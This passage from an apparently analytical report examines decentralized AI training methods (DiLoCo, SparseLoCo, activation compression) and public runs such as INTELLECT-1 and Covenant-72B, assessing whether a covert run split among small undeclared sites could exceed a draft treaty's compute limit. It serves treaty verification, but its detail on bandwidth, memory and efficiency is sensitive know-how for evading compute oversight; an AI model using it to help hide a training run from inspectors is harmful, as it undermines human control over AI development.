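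DeMo also requires an exchange at every step. It cuts the data 85-fold relative to 16-bit gradients, or about 170-fold relative to the 32-bit numbers in Epoch AI's example. That would leave about 31 years of transmission.

### SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues' SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations with top-k sparsification and two-bit quantization. Simply compressing DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients works badly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect this is because the outer optimizer's momentum keeps pushing in the direction of the few large entries that were sent, until those entries dominate later updates.

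They drop the outer momentum and rely on the stored leftovers instead, since these also accumulate past updates. To check that this was plausible, they gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum buffer and removed the largest quarter of the entries after every exchange. The loss was 2.761, almost the same as DiLoCo's 2.760. Without any outer momentum, it rose to 2.868.

The main comparison used eight replicas of the 512-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps:

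| Method | Share of entries sent | Exchanges | Message size | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When SparseLoCo sent 3.12 percent of the entries, it almost matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. It did about as well on a small model with a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek-V3 also uses. In this design, each token passes through only some of the parameters.

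Sending only a small share of the entries harms model quality more when the replicas train alone for longer. More steps change more of the parameters substantially, so each replica has more changes to send. With 50 steps between exchanges, sending 3.12 percent of the entries gave a loss of 2.83. At 1.56 percent, the share that Lidin and colleagues sent, the loss was 2.89 with eight replicas and 3.00 with 32. Combining longer intervals with smaller messages multiplies the savings in data sent, but it also compounds the harm to model quality.

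Sending more data is not always better, however. With 32 replicas and 50 steps, loss was lowest when each replica sent about 6 percent of its update, and it was higher at 25 percent than at 1.56 percent. When a replica sends most of its update, too little remains in the buffer to act as momentum. On the largest model in these controlled comparisons, which had two billion parameters and 16 replicas, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

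### The 671-billion-parameter model again

Applying Lidin and colleagues' compression to Epoch AI's example gives:

| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronization | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| One exchange every 100 steps | 2,350 | 8.3 days | 53 years |
| The same, compressed 146 times | 2,350 | 82 minutes | 4.4 months |

The requirement falls by a factor of about 14,600, so a verifier can't rule out a joint run just because the sites have consumer internet lines. But the last row is optimistic because it assumes the sites exchange updates every 100 steps. Lidin and colleagues exchanged them every 30 steps, and at that interval the total would be about 15 months. The calculation also keeps the number of steps fixed, although the sites would need extra training to make up for the lost quality.

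Download time also depends on the number of sites. The sum includes only one incoming message per site at each exchange, but in Lidin and colleagues' system every site downloads the updates of all the other contributors and averages them itself. With 20 sites, each would download about 350 gigabytes per exchange. The downloads for the whole run would take three and a half years at 60 megabits per second, or about five months at the 500 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed.

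Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome, and gradient compression doesn't reduce the amount needed. At the ratio given for Streaming DiLoCo, a full replica of a 671-billion-parameter model would need more than 7,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, the most that can go undeclared under the draft treaty, have 1,280 gigabytes in total.

### Splitting the model between sites

Sites too small for a whole replica can each hold a part of one. Developers already divide large models this way inside data centers. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s and divided the work in four ways at once. *Agora* (2026) explains that engineers arrange these divisions so that the heaviest traffic uses the fastest links.

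Splitting individual layers among chips creates some of the heaviest traffic, because the chips must combine their results after every layer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) identifies the traffic from such methods as the main reason large-model training needs connections approaching a terabyte per second. Pipeline parallelism creates less traffic. Each site holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends its results, called activations, to the site with the next stage. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the sites in reverse order. To keep every site busy, the developer divides each batch into small portions so that the stages can work on different portions at the same time.

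Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) observed in *SWARM Parallelism* that pipelines become easier to run over slow links as models widen. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token between layers. Doubling the width doubles the amount of data a stage has to send, but it quadruples the computation for most of the stage's matrices, because they grow in both dimensions. The sites therefore spend a larger share of their time calculating. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, while the result contains only n² numbers to send.

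A test of this idea used one V100 chip per stage and links of 500 megabits per second. The chips were busy 18 percent of the time with a small model's layers, 32 percent with layers 4,096 values wide, and 82 percent with layers 12,288 values wide, the width of GPT-3's. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, lowered the last figure to 60 percent. The V100 is several generations old, and an H100 would be busy much less of the time on the same link because it would finish its calculations sooner and then wait longer for the network.

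An ordinary pipeline also stops when any site fails. In Ryabinin and colleagues' SWARM system, several machines serve each stage, and the software sends each portion of data to whichever is available and fast. If a stage loses too many machines, others can move to it from other stages. The team trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 low-power cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time. The model learned at about the same rate as with ordinary data parallelism. It had only one billion parameters, but it reused them so often that each training step took as much computation as a step of a 13-billion-parameter model.

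### Compressing activations

Sites running a pipeline can't reduce traffic by waiting 100 steps between exchanges, as they can with DiLoCo, because each stage needs activations from the previous one before it can start work. In Epoch AI's example, each token's activations are about 7,000 numbers. At 16 bits per number, sending them forward and the gradients back for 14.8 trillion tokens would occupy a 60-megabit link for more than 1,700 years. Several pipelines could split the data and shorten that time, but without compression, finishing within months would require thousands of pipelines.

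The methods that compress gradients well work poorly on activations. An error in an activation passes through all the remaining layers and can grow on the way, whereas an error in a gradient slightly misdirects one update, and error feedback can correct it later. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025), a paper from the startup Pluralis Research, tested top-k and a related method at 100-fold compression, and quantization at 16-fold, the most that 16-bit numbers allow. Training did not succeed with any of the three.

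Ramasinghe and colleagues change the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which one stage sends to the next. The total has 4,096 entries, but they restrict the final matrices in each layer so that these additions can vary in only 40 independent directions. Every site has a copy of the 40 directions in advance, so the sender transmits 40 numbers and the receiver reconstructs the rest exactly. The model's initial representation of each token doesn't fit into the 40 directions, but the receiver can look most of it up in a fixed table. The gradients sent back are compressed using the same 40 directions.

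With this method, a two-billion-parameter model on simulated 80-megabit links processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 without compression and 603 on data-center links. The team then split an eight-billion-parameter model among machines in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, with connections of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training was as fast as in a single region and 13 times faster than without compression. The chips were again slow, and Ramasinghe and colleagues say the approach is mainly meant for low-end hardware. In Epoch AI's example, 100-fold compression would reduce the 1,700 years to about 17 for one pipeline.

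This compression loses no data in transit, but it restricts how the model can learn. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticizes the restrictions as intrusive, partly because they require a modified optimizer. Reports conflict on whether the compression harms the model. Ramasinghe and colleagues report no loss of quality. Their 640-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. An outside group that adapted the method found a clear loss.

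### Combining the two routes

That group, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, wanted to let several small sites jointly hold one replica. Each replica was a pipeline with compressed activations, and the replicas exchanged updates through SparseLoCo every 50 steps. The added loss, compared with SparseLoCo alone, depended on how much they compressed the activations:

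| Reduction in activation traffic | Added loss, all replicas compressed | Added loss, half of them compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 99.0% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 99.9% | 12.4% | 9.8% |

These figures are for a model with 512 million parameters. At the mildest compression, 20 percent more training nearly closed the gap when half of the replicas were uncompressed (a loss of 2.75 against 2.73). Obeidi and colleagues got worse results than Pluralis with a simplified version of its method, but restoring the parts they had left out did not help. At one billion parameters, the degradation at the mildest compression rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent, although that test also used different settings. Obeidi and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as consistent with the smaller models.

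Pluralis has since turned to adapting pre-trained models, which is relevant to the draft treaty's lower limit for post-training. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) compressed both the activations and the updates between replicas over connections of about 200 megabits per second. Training ran more than 40 times faster than without compression and produced models that were just as good. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to eliminate the backward half of a pipeline's traffic by training each stage without gradients from later stages. This method could also be combined with infrequent exchanges between replicas.

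Nobody has combined these methods on a model with 671 billion parameters. The largest published run over slow links, in *DiLoCoX* (2025), trained a model with 107 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many. Its network carried one gigabit per second, about 17 times as much as the line in the example. Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail at scale or in combination, but thinks there are enough of them that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the size of decentralized runs soon.

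## What have public training runs over the internet achieved?

Volunteers have trained language models together over the internet since at least 2021, when 30 Bengali speakers and 10 outside collaborators built one for Bengali. The median volunteer contributed about a day and a half of chip time, according to *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021). By March 2026, a company had used the methods described above to train a model with almost half the computation needed to reach the draft treaty's prohibition threshold.

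### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, the first well-documented run to span several continents, between 10 October and 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 contributors, both companies and individuals, with hardware in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold.

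Each replica ran on a server with eight H100s. The run began with four servers and grew to 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers. A replica trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its pseudo-gradient at 8 bits per number. This cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

Exchanges took longer when the servers were farther apart. The median was 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread across three continents. As a result, chips spent 96 percent of the time computing within the United States and 83 percent across three continents. They ran at 43 percent of their rated peak speed with no communication, 41 percent within the United States and 36 percent across three continents.

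Connections between the servers ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second and were unreliable. A fast connection could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason, and some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the connections and changed the order in which servers passed data along. Whenever a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The run coped with servers leaving one at a time, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the developers resumed from an earlier saved state, which delayed the run.

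INTELLECT-1 was roughly as capable as expected for the computation used to train it, or somewhat weaker. It answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two of Meta's first LLaMA models had also trained on a trillion tokens. The smaller, with 30 percent less computation than INTELLECT-1, scored 35.1 percent, and the larger, with 30 percent more, scored 46.9 percent. Both beat INTELLECT-1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text. Epoch AI combined the published scores into a single index and put INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time trained with similar computation. It concludes that the loss from low-communication training looks modest. These comparisons are loose because the models were trained on different data, so a weak score could reflect the data as easily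 as the training method.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues, most of them at the company Covenant AI, reported a run eight times as large in March 2026. Their model, Covenant-72B, has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 48 times the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold and 48 percent of the level the treaty prohibits.

INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors, but anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could join Covenant-72B without permission. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so each participant had at least 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty would allow to go undeclared. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. At about 21 minutes per round, the run's 6,190 rounds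 would have taken three months.

Participants earned digital tokens on Bittensor, a network that keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a public ledger shared among many computers. Because some might try to get paid for copied or useless updates, a program called a validator measured the model's error on a small batch of data before and after applying each update it tested. It also checked whether the update reduced error more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which a copied update would not do. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system left out about 30 percent of them, partly because it always kept some participants in reserve.

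#### How efficient was the run?

In each round, participants had a fixed 20 minutes for 30 training steps, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The reported figure of 94.5 percent of time spent computing comes from these durations.

The connection speeds given in the paper are too slow for those 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues assume at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With 146-fold compression, one update of this model is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them per round. That would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, and the upload would take another two and a half, so the share of time spent computing would fall to about 60 percent. Downloading everything in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second. The numbers would roughly agree if the paper meant megabytes per second, which would make the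 connections eight times faster. If so, Covenant-72B is good evidence for training over the connections that data centers buy, and much weaker evidence for training over household ones.

The share of time spent computing also doesn't measure how efficiently the chips ran. By the 6ND rule, each replica performed about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its 20 minutes, a quarter of what eight B200s could do at their rated 16-bit speed. Part of the gap probably comes from the fixed window, which had to be long enough for slower participants. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent of rated speed when they calculated how long an undeclared cluster would need to reach the treaty's limits. At this run's rate, it would take about twice as long.

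#### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and several other models in the same way, without worked examples. ARC-Challenge, in the table, is a set of difficult school science questions. The FLOP figures were calculated with the 6ND rule.

| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
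| Llama 2 7B | Data center | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 65B | Data center | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B was trained with 43 percent less computation than Llama 2 70B. It did better on two of seven tests and worse on five, mostly by small margins, though both models are weak by 2026 standards. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark calls the two models' performance a match and notes that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

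Better data also explains part of the result. Shortly before the end of pre-training, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both of the large models it was compared with. A final phase on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, raised the score to 67.1. That phase made up little more than 1 percent of the training data, and Meta could have used a similar one for Llama 2. The comparison with Llama 2 therefore shows that splitting the run did not ruin the model, but not how much better the same data and chips would have done in one building.

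### Consilience, the Pluralis runs and Orion-100B

Between these two runs, Nous Research used DeMo, its method of sending only the strongest patterns in each update, to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Only approved contributors could take part. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had processed 1.2 trillion tokens and used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, yet it scored lower on all seven tests. Its score of 24.2 percent on MMLU, which has four answers to each question, is no better than guessing. The run was still under way then, and a final phase on better data might have helped, as it did for Covenant-72B. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge such runs by their FLOP alone.

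Pluralis Research has trained two models that no participant needs to hold in full. One is the eight-billion-parameter model described above, which it split among machines in four regions. Epoch AI places its training compute between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the bottom of that range would mean training on more than a trillion tokens, which seems like a lot for the slow chips involved. The other model has 7.5 billion parameters. Pluralis opened that run to the public and used more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world. No other run in this group used as many separate machines.

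The largest public run by parameter count is Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters divided into 16 stages, with three chips working on each. The 48 chips were in five data centers in the United States. Compression reduced the data passed between stages 64-fold, and training ran at about 65 percent of the speed that Macrocosmos expects from the same chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B, so the run tested the network but produced no useful model. In an earlier attempt, in June 2025, the same team opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone, and the system collapsed almost at once from overload and deliberate attacks by participants.

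| Run | Date | Parameters | FLOP | Sites or machines | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers in 8 data centers | 0.5–4 Gb/s |
| Pluralis 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | At least 6 × 10²² (Epoch AI) | Machines in 4 regions | 60–350 Mb/s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | Internet |
| Pluralis 7.5B | By Dec 2025 | 7.5 billion | — | Over 1,700 consumer chips | "Low bandwidth" |
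| Covenant-72B | Reported Mar 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | 500 Mb/s down, 110 up, as stated |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips in 5 data centers | Median 1.3 Gb/s down, 0.9 up |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest finished run of this kind as of December 2026, though two others could be larger. Consilience may have used slightly more computation by the end of 2025 if, as seems likely, it is the run at the top of Epoch AI's range. For the other, slides by Ciccone (2025) describe a plan to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens at several of Europe's public computing centers. That would take 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit. By then, the project had trained on the first 2.5 trillion tokens at a single center and was beginning to test DiLoCo.

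DiLoCoX, with 107 billion parameters, is larger than any model in the table. But even 0G, the company that promotes it, describes it as a training framework and contrasts it with Covenant-72B, a model that anyone can download.

### Have the companies stayed with the approach?

Prime Intellect followed INTELLECT-1 with *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reinforcement-learning run on a network open to anyone. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, according to Epoch AI. Covenant AI, Pluralis and Macrocosmos have announced further work on decentralized training. Google, by contrast, wants to use spare capacity and older chips in its own data centers, according to Google DeepMind (2026), which presented the method behind its four-region run.

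Epoch AI expects the leading AI companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford data centers that do the job more efficiently. That is a sound prediction about commercial training, but it gives treaty inspectors little reassurance. Companies can now legally train in a single data center, which is usually cheaper than spreading the run across many sites. Under the draft treaty, that data center would be inspected, and a developer determined to exceed the compute limit might accept considerable inefficiency to avoid inspection.

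### What do public runs reveal about a secret one?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. That gap matters a great deal for laws aimed at the most advanced companies, but much less for the draft treaty, which sets its limit far below the frontier. Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of that limit, with participants who had never met and could leave at any time.

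A government or company running its own sites would avoid some of Covenant AI's difficulties. It would not have to pay strangers, test every update for fraud or keep participants in reserve. Its sites would presumably stay in the run longer. In these respects an open run is harder than a covert one, so a single well-funded developer could achieve higher efficiency than an open run does.

The size of the sites is a point in the treaty's favor. INTELLECT-1's replicas each fit on eight H100s, half the amount that may go undeclared, but the model was small. Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters, and each participant needed more hardware than the limit allows. Orion-100B stayed under the limit by dividing the model among machines, but it ran for only two days. None of these developers has trained a model as large as Covenant-72B to completion on sites that the treaty would leave undeclared.

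The runs also did not test whether a developer could keep one secret. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard and thanked its contributors by name. Covenant AI's participants registered on a public ledger. Prime Intellect sent its data through a commercial private-network service, and Covenant AI's participants exchanged updates through the cloud company Cloudflare. Either provider could have noticed the traffic or refused to carry it. Nobody involved had any reason to conceal chip purchases, electricity use or the purpose of the work, so the runs don't show how soon an intelligence service would notice a hidden one.

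### Could anyone stop a collectively trained model?

Supporters of decentralized training see its openness as a safety benefit. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that the rising cost of training is concentrating AI in a few companies and states, creating points of control that someone could capture or misuse. They see open-source developers as the best counterweight, but say these developers lack the computing power to keep up unless they pool it. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's training data, code and copies of the model from different stages of training so outsiders could study how it developed. Clark likewise presents Covenant-72B as a challenge to the political economy of AI.

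The opposing worry is that if thousands of people hold and train a model together, no single party can halt it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* gave this worry its name, but sides with the supporters. It argues that transparency, shared governance and wide access would make collective training less dangerous than training by a handful of companies. Kryś and colleagues share the worry.

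The two sides disagree mainly about whether a powerful model is more dangerous when a few people control it or when nobody does. Someone who fears a company or government seizing power through AI will welcome a system that no single party can shut off. The MIRI treaty is based on the fear that any superintelligence would escape human control, whoever built it, and wide participation doesn't address that danger. Transparency would help the treaty's inspectors, but a ban would give participants a reason to hide their work.

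Training Covenant-72B still depended on central services. A validator decided which updates counted, and participants needed the shared storage and the token payments. In April 2026, a month after the model's release, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending the company's token income and shutting down its infrastructure there without consent. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Dare called the network's shared governance a pretense. Steeves did not directly answer the accusations. If they are true, one man could cut off funding to the most successful decentralized training project, though he could not have recalled Covenant-72B because the company had already published it for anyone to copy.

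The same is true of any published model, wherever its developer trained it. Models that participants hold only in pieces, as in Pluralis's system, are easier to stop in one way. If nobody has collected the pieces, the model works only while enough participants stay connected. No single participant can shut it down, but the authorities could do so by removing every machine that holds one of the necessary pieces.

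Authorities can stop an unfinished run more easily than a published model, provided they can identify the run's center, but developers are trying to remove that center. Macrocosmos chose and rented all the hardware for Orion-100B. Cruz lists contributions from untrusted outsiders as a later stage of the project and says this would remove the last centralized part of the system.

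## How much efficiency is lost when a run is split among many sites?

Splitting a run wastes computation in two ways. Chips sit idle while they wait for the network, and the work they do improves the model less than the same work would at one site. The second loss is hard to estimate from public runs because nobody has, for example, retrained Covenant-72B at one site for comparison. Researchers have made that comparison with smaller models, training each one both ways on the same amount of text.

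Researchers usually report the result as a percentage difference in loss, and even a small difference can represent a lot of computation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size, to ordinary training. By its formula, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes a model 11 percent larger trained on 11 percent more text, which requires 23 percent more computation. A split run whose loss is 1 percent higher than that of an ordinary run using the same computation has therefore wasted almost a fifth of its computation.

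### Why separate replicas waste computation

The best-known cause of lost efficiency is drift between replicas, which grows the longer they train alone. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model ended with a 2 percent higher loss when they exchanged updates every 240 steps instead of every 30. *NoLoCo* (2025) reports that replicas spread apart early in training, when step sizes are largest, and come back together as step sizes shrink.

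Averaging causes a separate loss, even if the replicas have no time to drift. Experimenters usually hold the total batch fixed, so adding replicas leaves each one with less text per step and a noisier gradient. In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients before the optimizer acts, which removes much of the noise. DiLoCo averages only after each replica's optimizer has acted on its own noisy gradient.

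The order matters because optimizers such as AdamW rescale gradients. Suppose two replicas calculate gradients of 4 and −2 for the same parameter. Data parallelism averages them to 1, so the parameter moves. If each replica instead rescaled its own gradient to a standard size before averaging, the two would become 1 and −1, which average to zero, and the parameter would not move.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, separated this effect from drift by making replicas average their parameters after every step. With 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, the loss was 9.6 percent higher than in ordinary training. With 30 steps between exchanges, it was 11.4 percent higher, so most of the harm seems to come from averaging. The split between the two causes is approximate, because the single-step test also left out DiLoCo's outer momentum.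 *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives a related result for a simpler optimizer, showing that several replicas produce noisier updates than one replica with the same total batch.

Compression adds a third loss, which error feedback reduces but does not eliminate. Limited memory adds a fourth, since a small site may be unable to hold a model large enough to use the computation well.

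### The DiLoCo scaling laws

The Google study by Charles and colleagues is the main evidence on how these losses change with model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The team tuned the learning rates and batch size for every combination so that poor settings would not put either method at a disadvantage. They then used the results to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and trained those models as a check.

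The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to ordinary training, calculated from the reported losses. A negative number means that DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
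| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Runs with more replicas did worse at every model size, but larger models lost less. With two replicas, DiLoCo overtook ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. With four, the penalty fell from 2 percent to 0.3 percent and then stopped falling. This may be because the team did not tune the two largest models directly, or because the benefit of size levels off. For eight replicas, the best evidence above 2.4 billion parameters comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, in which models of up to nine billion parameters scored within about a point of models trained the ordinary way.

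Charles and colleagues summarized the results in one formula, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 6.6 percent, and doubling the number of replicas raises it by 0.8 percent. The formula gives the same percentage penalty for models of every size, although the table shows that the penalty shrinks as models grow. The team made better predictions for the 2.4-billion-parameter models with a more flexible formula, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on the number of replicas.

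Nobody has established why larger models lose less efficiency. Rahman thinks this is because replicas with more parameters follow more similar paths as they train. Batch size probably contributes too. Charles and colleagues found that larger models train best with larger batches, so each replica gets more data per step and its gradient is less noisy.

Results conflict on whether larger models also tolerate longer intervals. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that lengthening the interval raised the loss less steeply for larger models. But when Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues lengthened the interval from 100 steps to 1,000, a model with 160 million parameters barely got worse, while models with 600 million and 1.5 billion got noticeably worse. Large models may tolerate moderate intervals well but not very long ones, though the two groups also used different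 data.

### From 8 sites to 10,000

A developer limited to very small sites might need hundreds or thousands of them, far more than the eight replicas in Google's study. Epoch AI made a rough estimate for that case. It reads the study as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so a split run needs 1.5 times as much to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then:

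extra computation at 10,000 sites = 1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and its result depends heavily on the starting point. Charles and colleagues' formula implies a factor of 1.6 at eight replicas, which extrapolates to nearly 9 at 10,000.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each doubling carries the same penalty. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tested up to 64 replicas of a model with 512 million parameters, and each doubling raised the loss by more than the last. Going from one replica to two raised it by 0.3 percent, from 8 to 16 by 1.2 percent, and from 32 to 64 by 3.5 percent. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues found the same pattern between 2 and 16 replicas of a smaller model, although they did not retune the settings for each number of replicas.

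With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863. A 178-million-parameter model trained the ordinary way reached 2.881 with an eighth of the computation. Splitting the larger model's training 64 ways therefore wasted almost seven-eighths of the computation. At Epoch AI's rate, it would have wasted just over half.

Better algorithms can recover much of this loss. The same researchers changed how DiLoCo combines updates so that a few dominant directions no longer outweigh the rest, and the penalty at 64 replicas fell from 8.7 to 3.2 percent. Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW with SPlus, an optimizer that spreads the noise in each replica's update more evenly across all directions, and the penalty at 96 replicas fell from 12 to 2.1 percent.

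The 2.1 percent figure somewhat understates the efficiency lost, because its baseline is SPlus at a single site, where another optimizer, SOAP, did better. SPlus on 96 replicas had a 3.9 percent higher loss than SOAP at a single site. By the scaling law for ordinary training, making up that difference would take a little more than twice the computation.

These are the most demanding published comparisons, all with 30 steps between exchanges:

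| Source | Parameters | Replicas | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% |
| *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, original DiLoCo | 512 million | 64 | 8.7% |
| The same, original DiLoCo | 178 million | 128 | 16.5% |
| The same, improved averaging | 178 million | 128 | 9.7% |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, AdamW | 512 million | 96 | 12% |
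| Belilovsky and colleagues, SPlus | 512 million | 96 | 2.1% |

Tests have used either many replicas or a large model, but nobody has published a controlled test that combines the two, as a covert run on thousands of small sites would. Results from small models probably overstate the efficiency penalty for a large one, but an estimate for 10,000 sites could still be several times too high or too low.

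### Small memories and over-training

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. The usual compute-optimal rule is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes computation C = 6ND, which becomes C = 120N² when D = 20N, so a developer with four times the computation should double both the model size and the amount of text. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the experiment behind this rule, which covered more than 400 models. It found problems with one of the original estimates, but in its corrected version model size and the amount of text still grow at equal rates.

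At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the best model under the rule has about 91 billion parameters and is trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. By Rahman's estimate, 91 billion is also roughly the largest model that fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the most an undeclared site may have. Memory therefore hardly restricts a run at the limit, but it does restrict larger runs. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the best size would be 290 billion parameters, which an undeclared site could not hold.

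The developer could still spend 10²⁵ FLOP on the 91-billion-parameter model, but this would take about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the recommended number. Such a model is over-trained. It keeps improving as it processes more text, but more slowly than a larger model would with the same computation. Rahman expresses the waste as a factor χ (the Greek letter chi), the share of the computation that a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same quality:

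| Text relative to the optimal amount | χ |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.96 |
| 7 times | 0.63 |
| 10 times | 0.54 |
| 21 times | 0.37 |
| 51 times | 0.21 |

Over-training doesn't seem to make splitting a run more harmful. When Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times the optimal amount of text, DiLoCo with up to four replicas kept pace with ordinary training.

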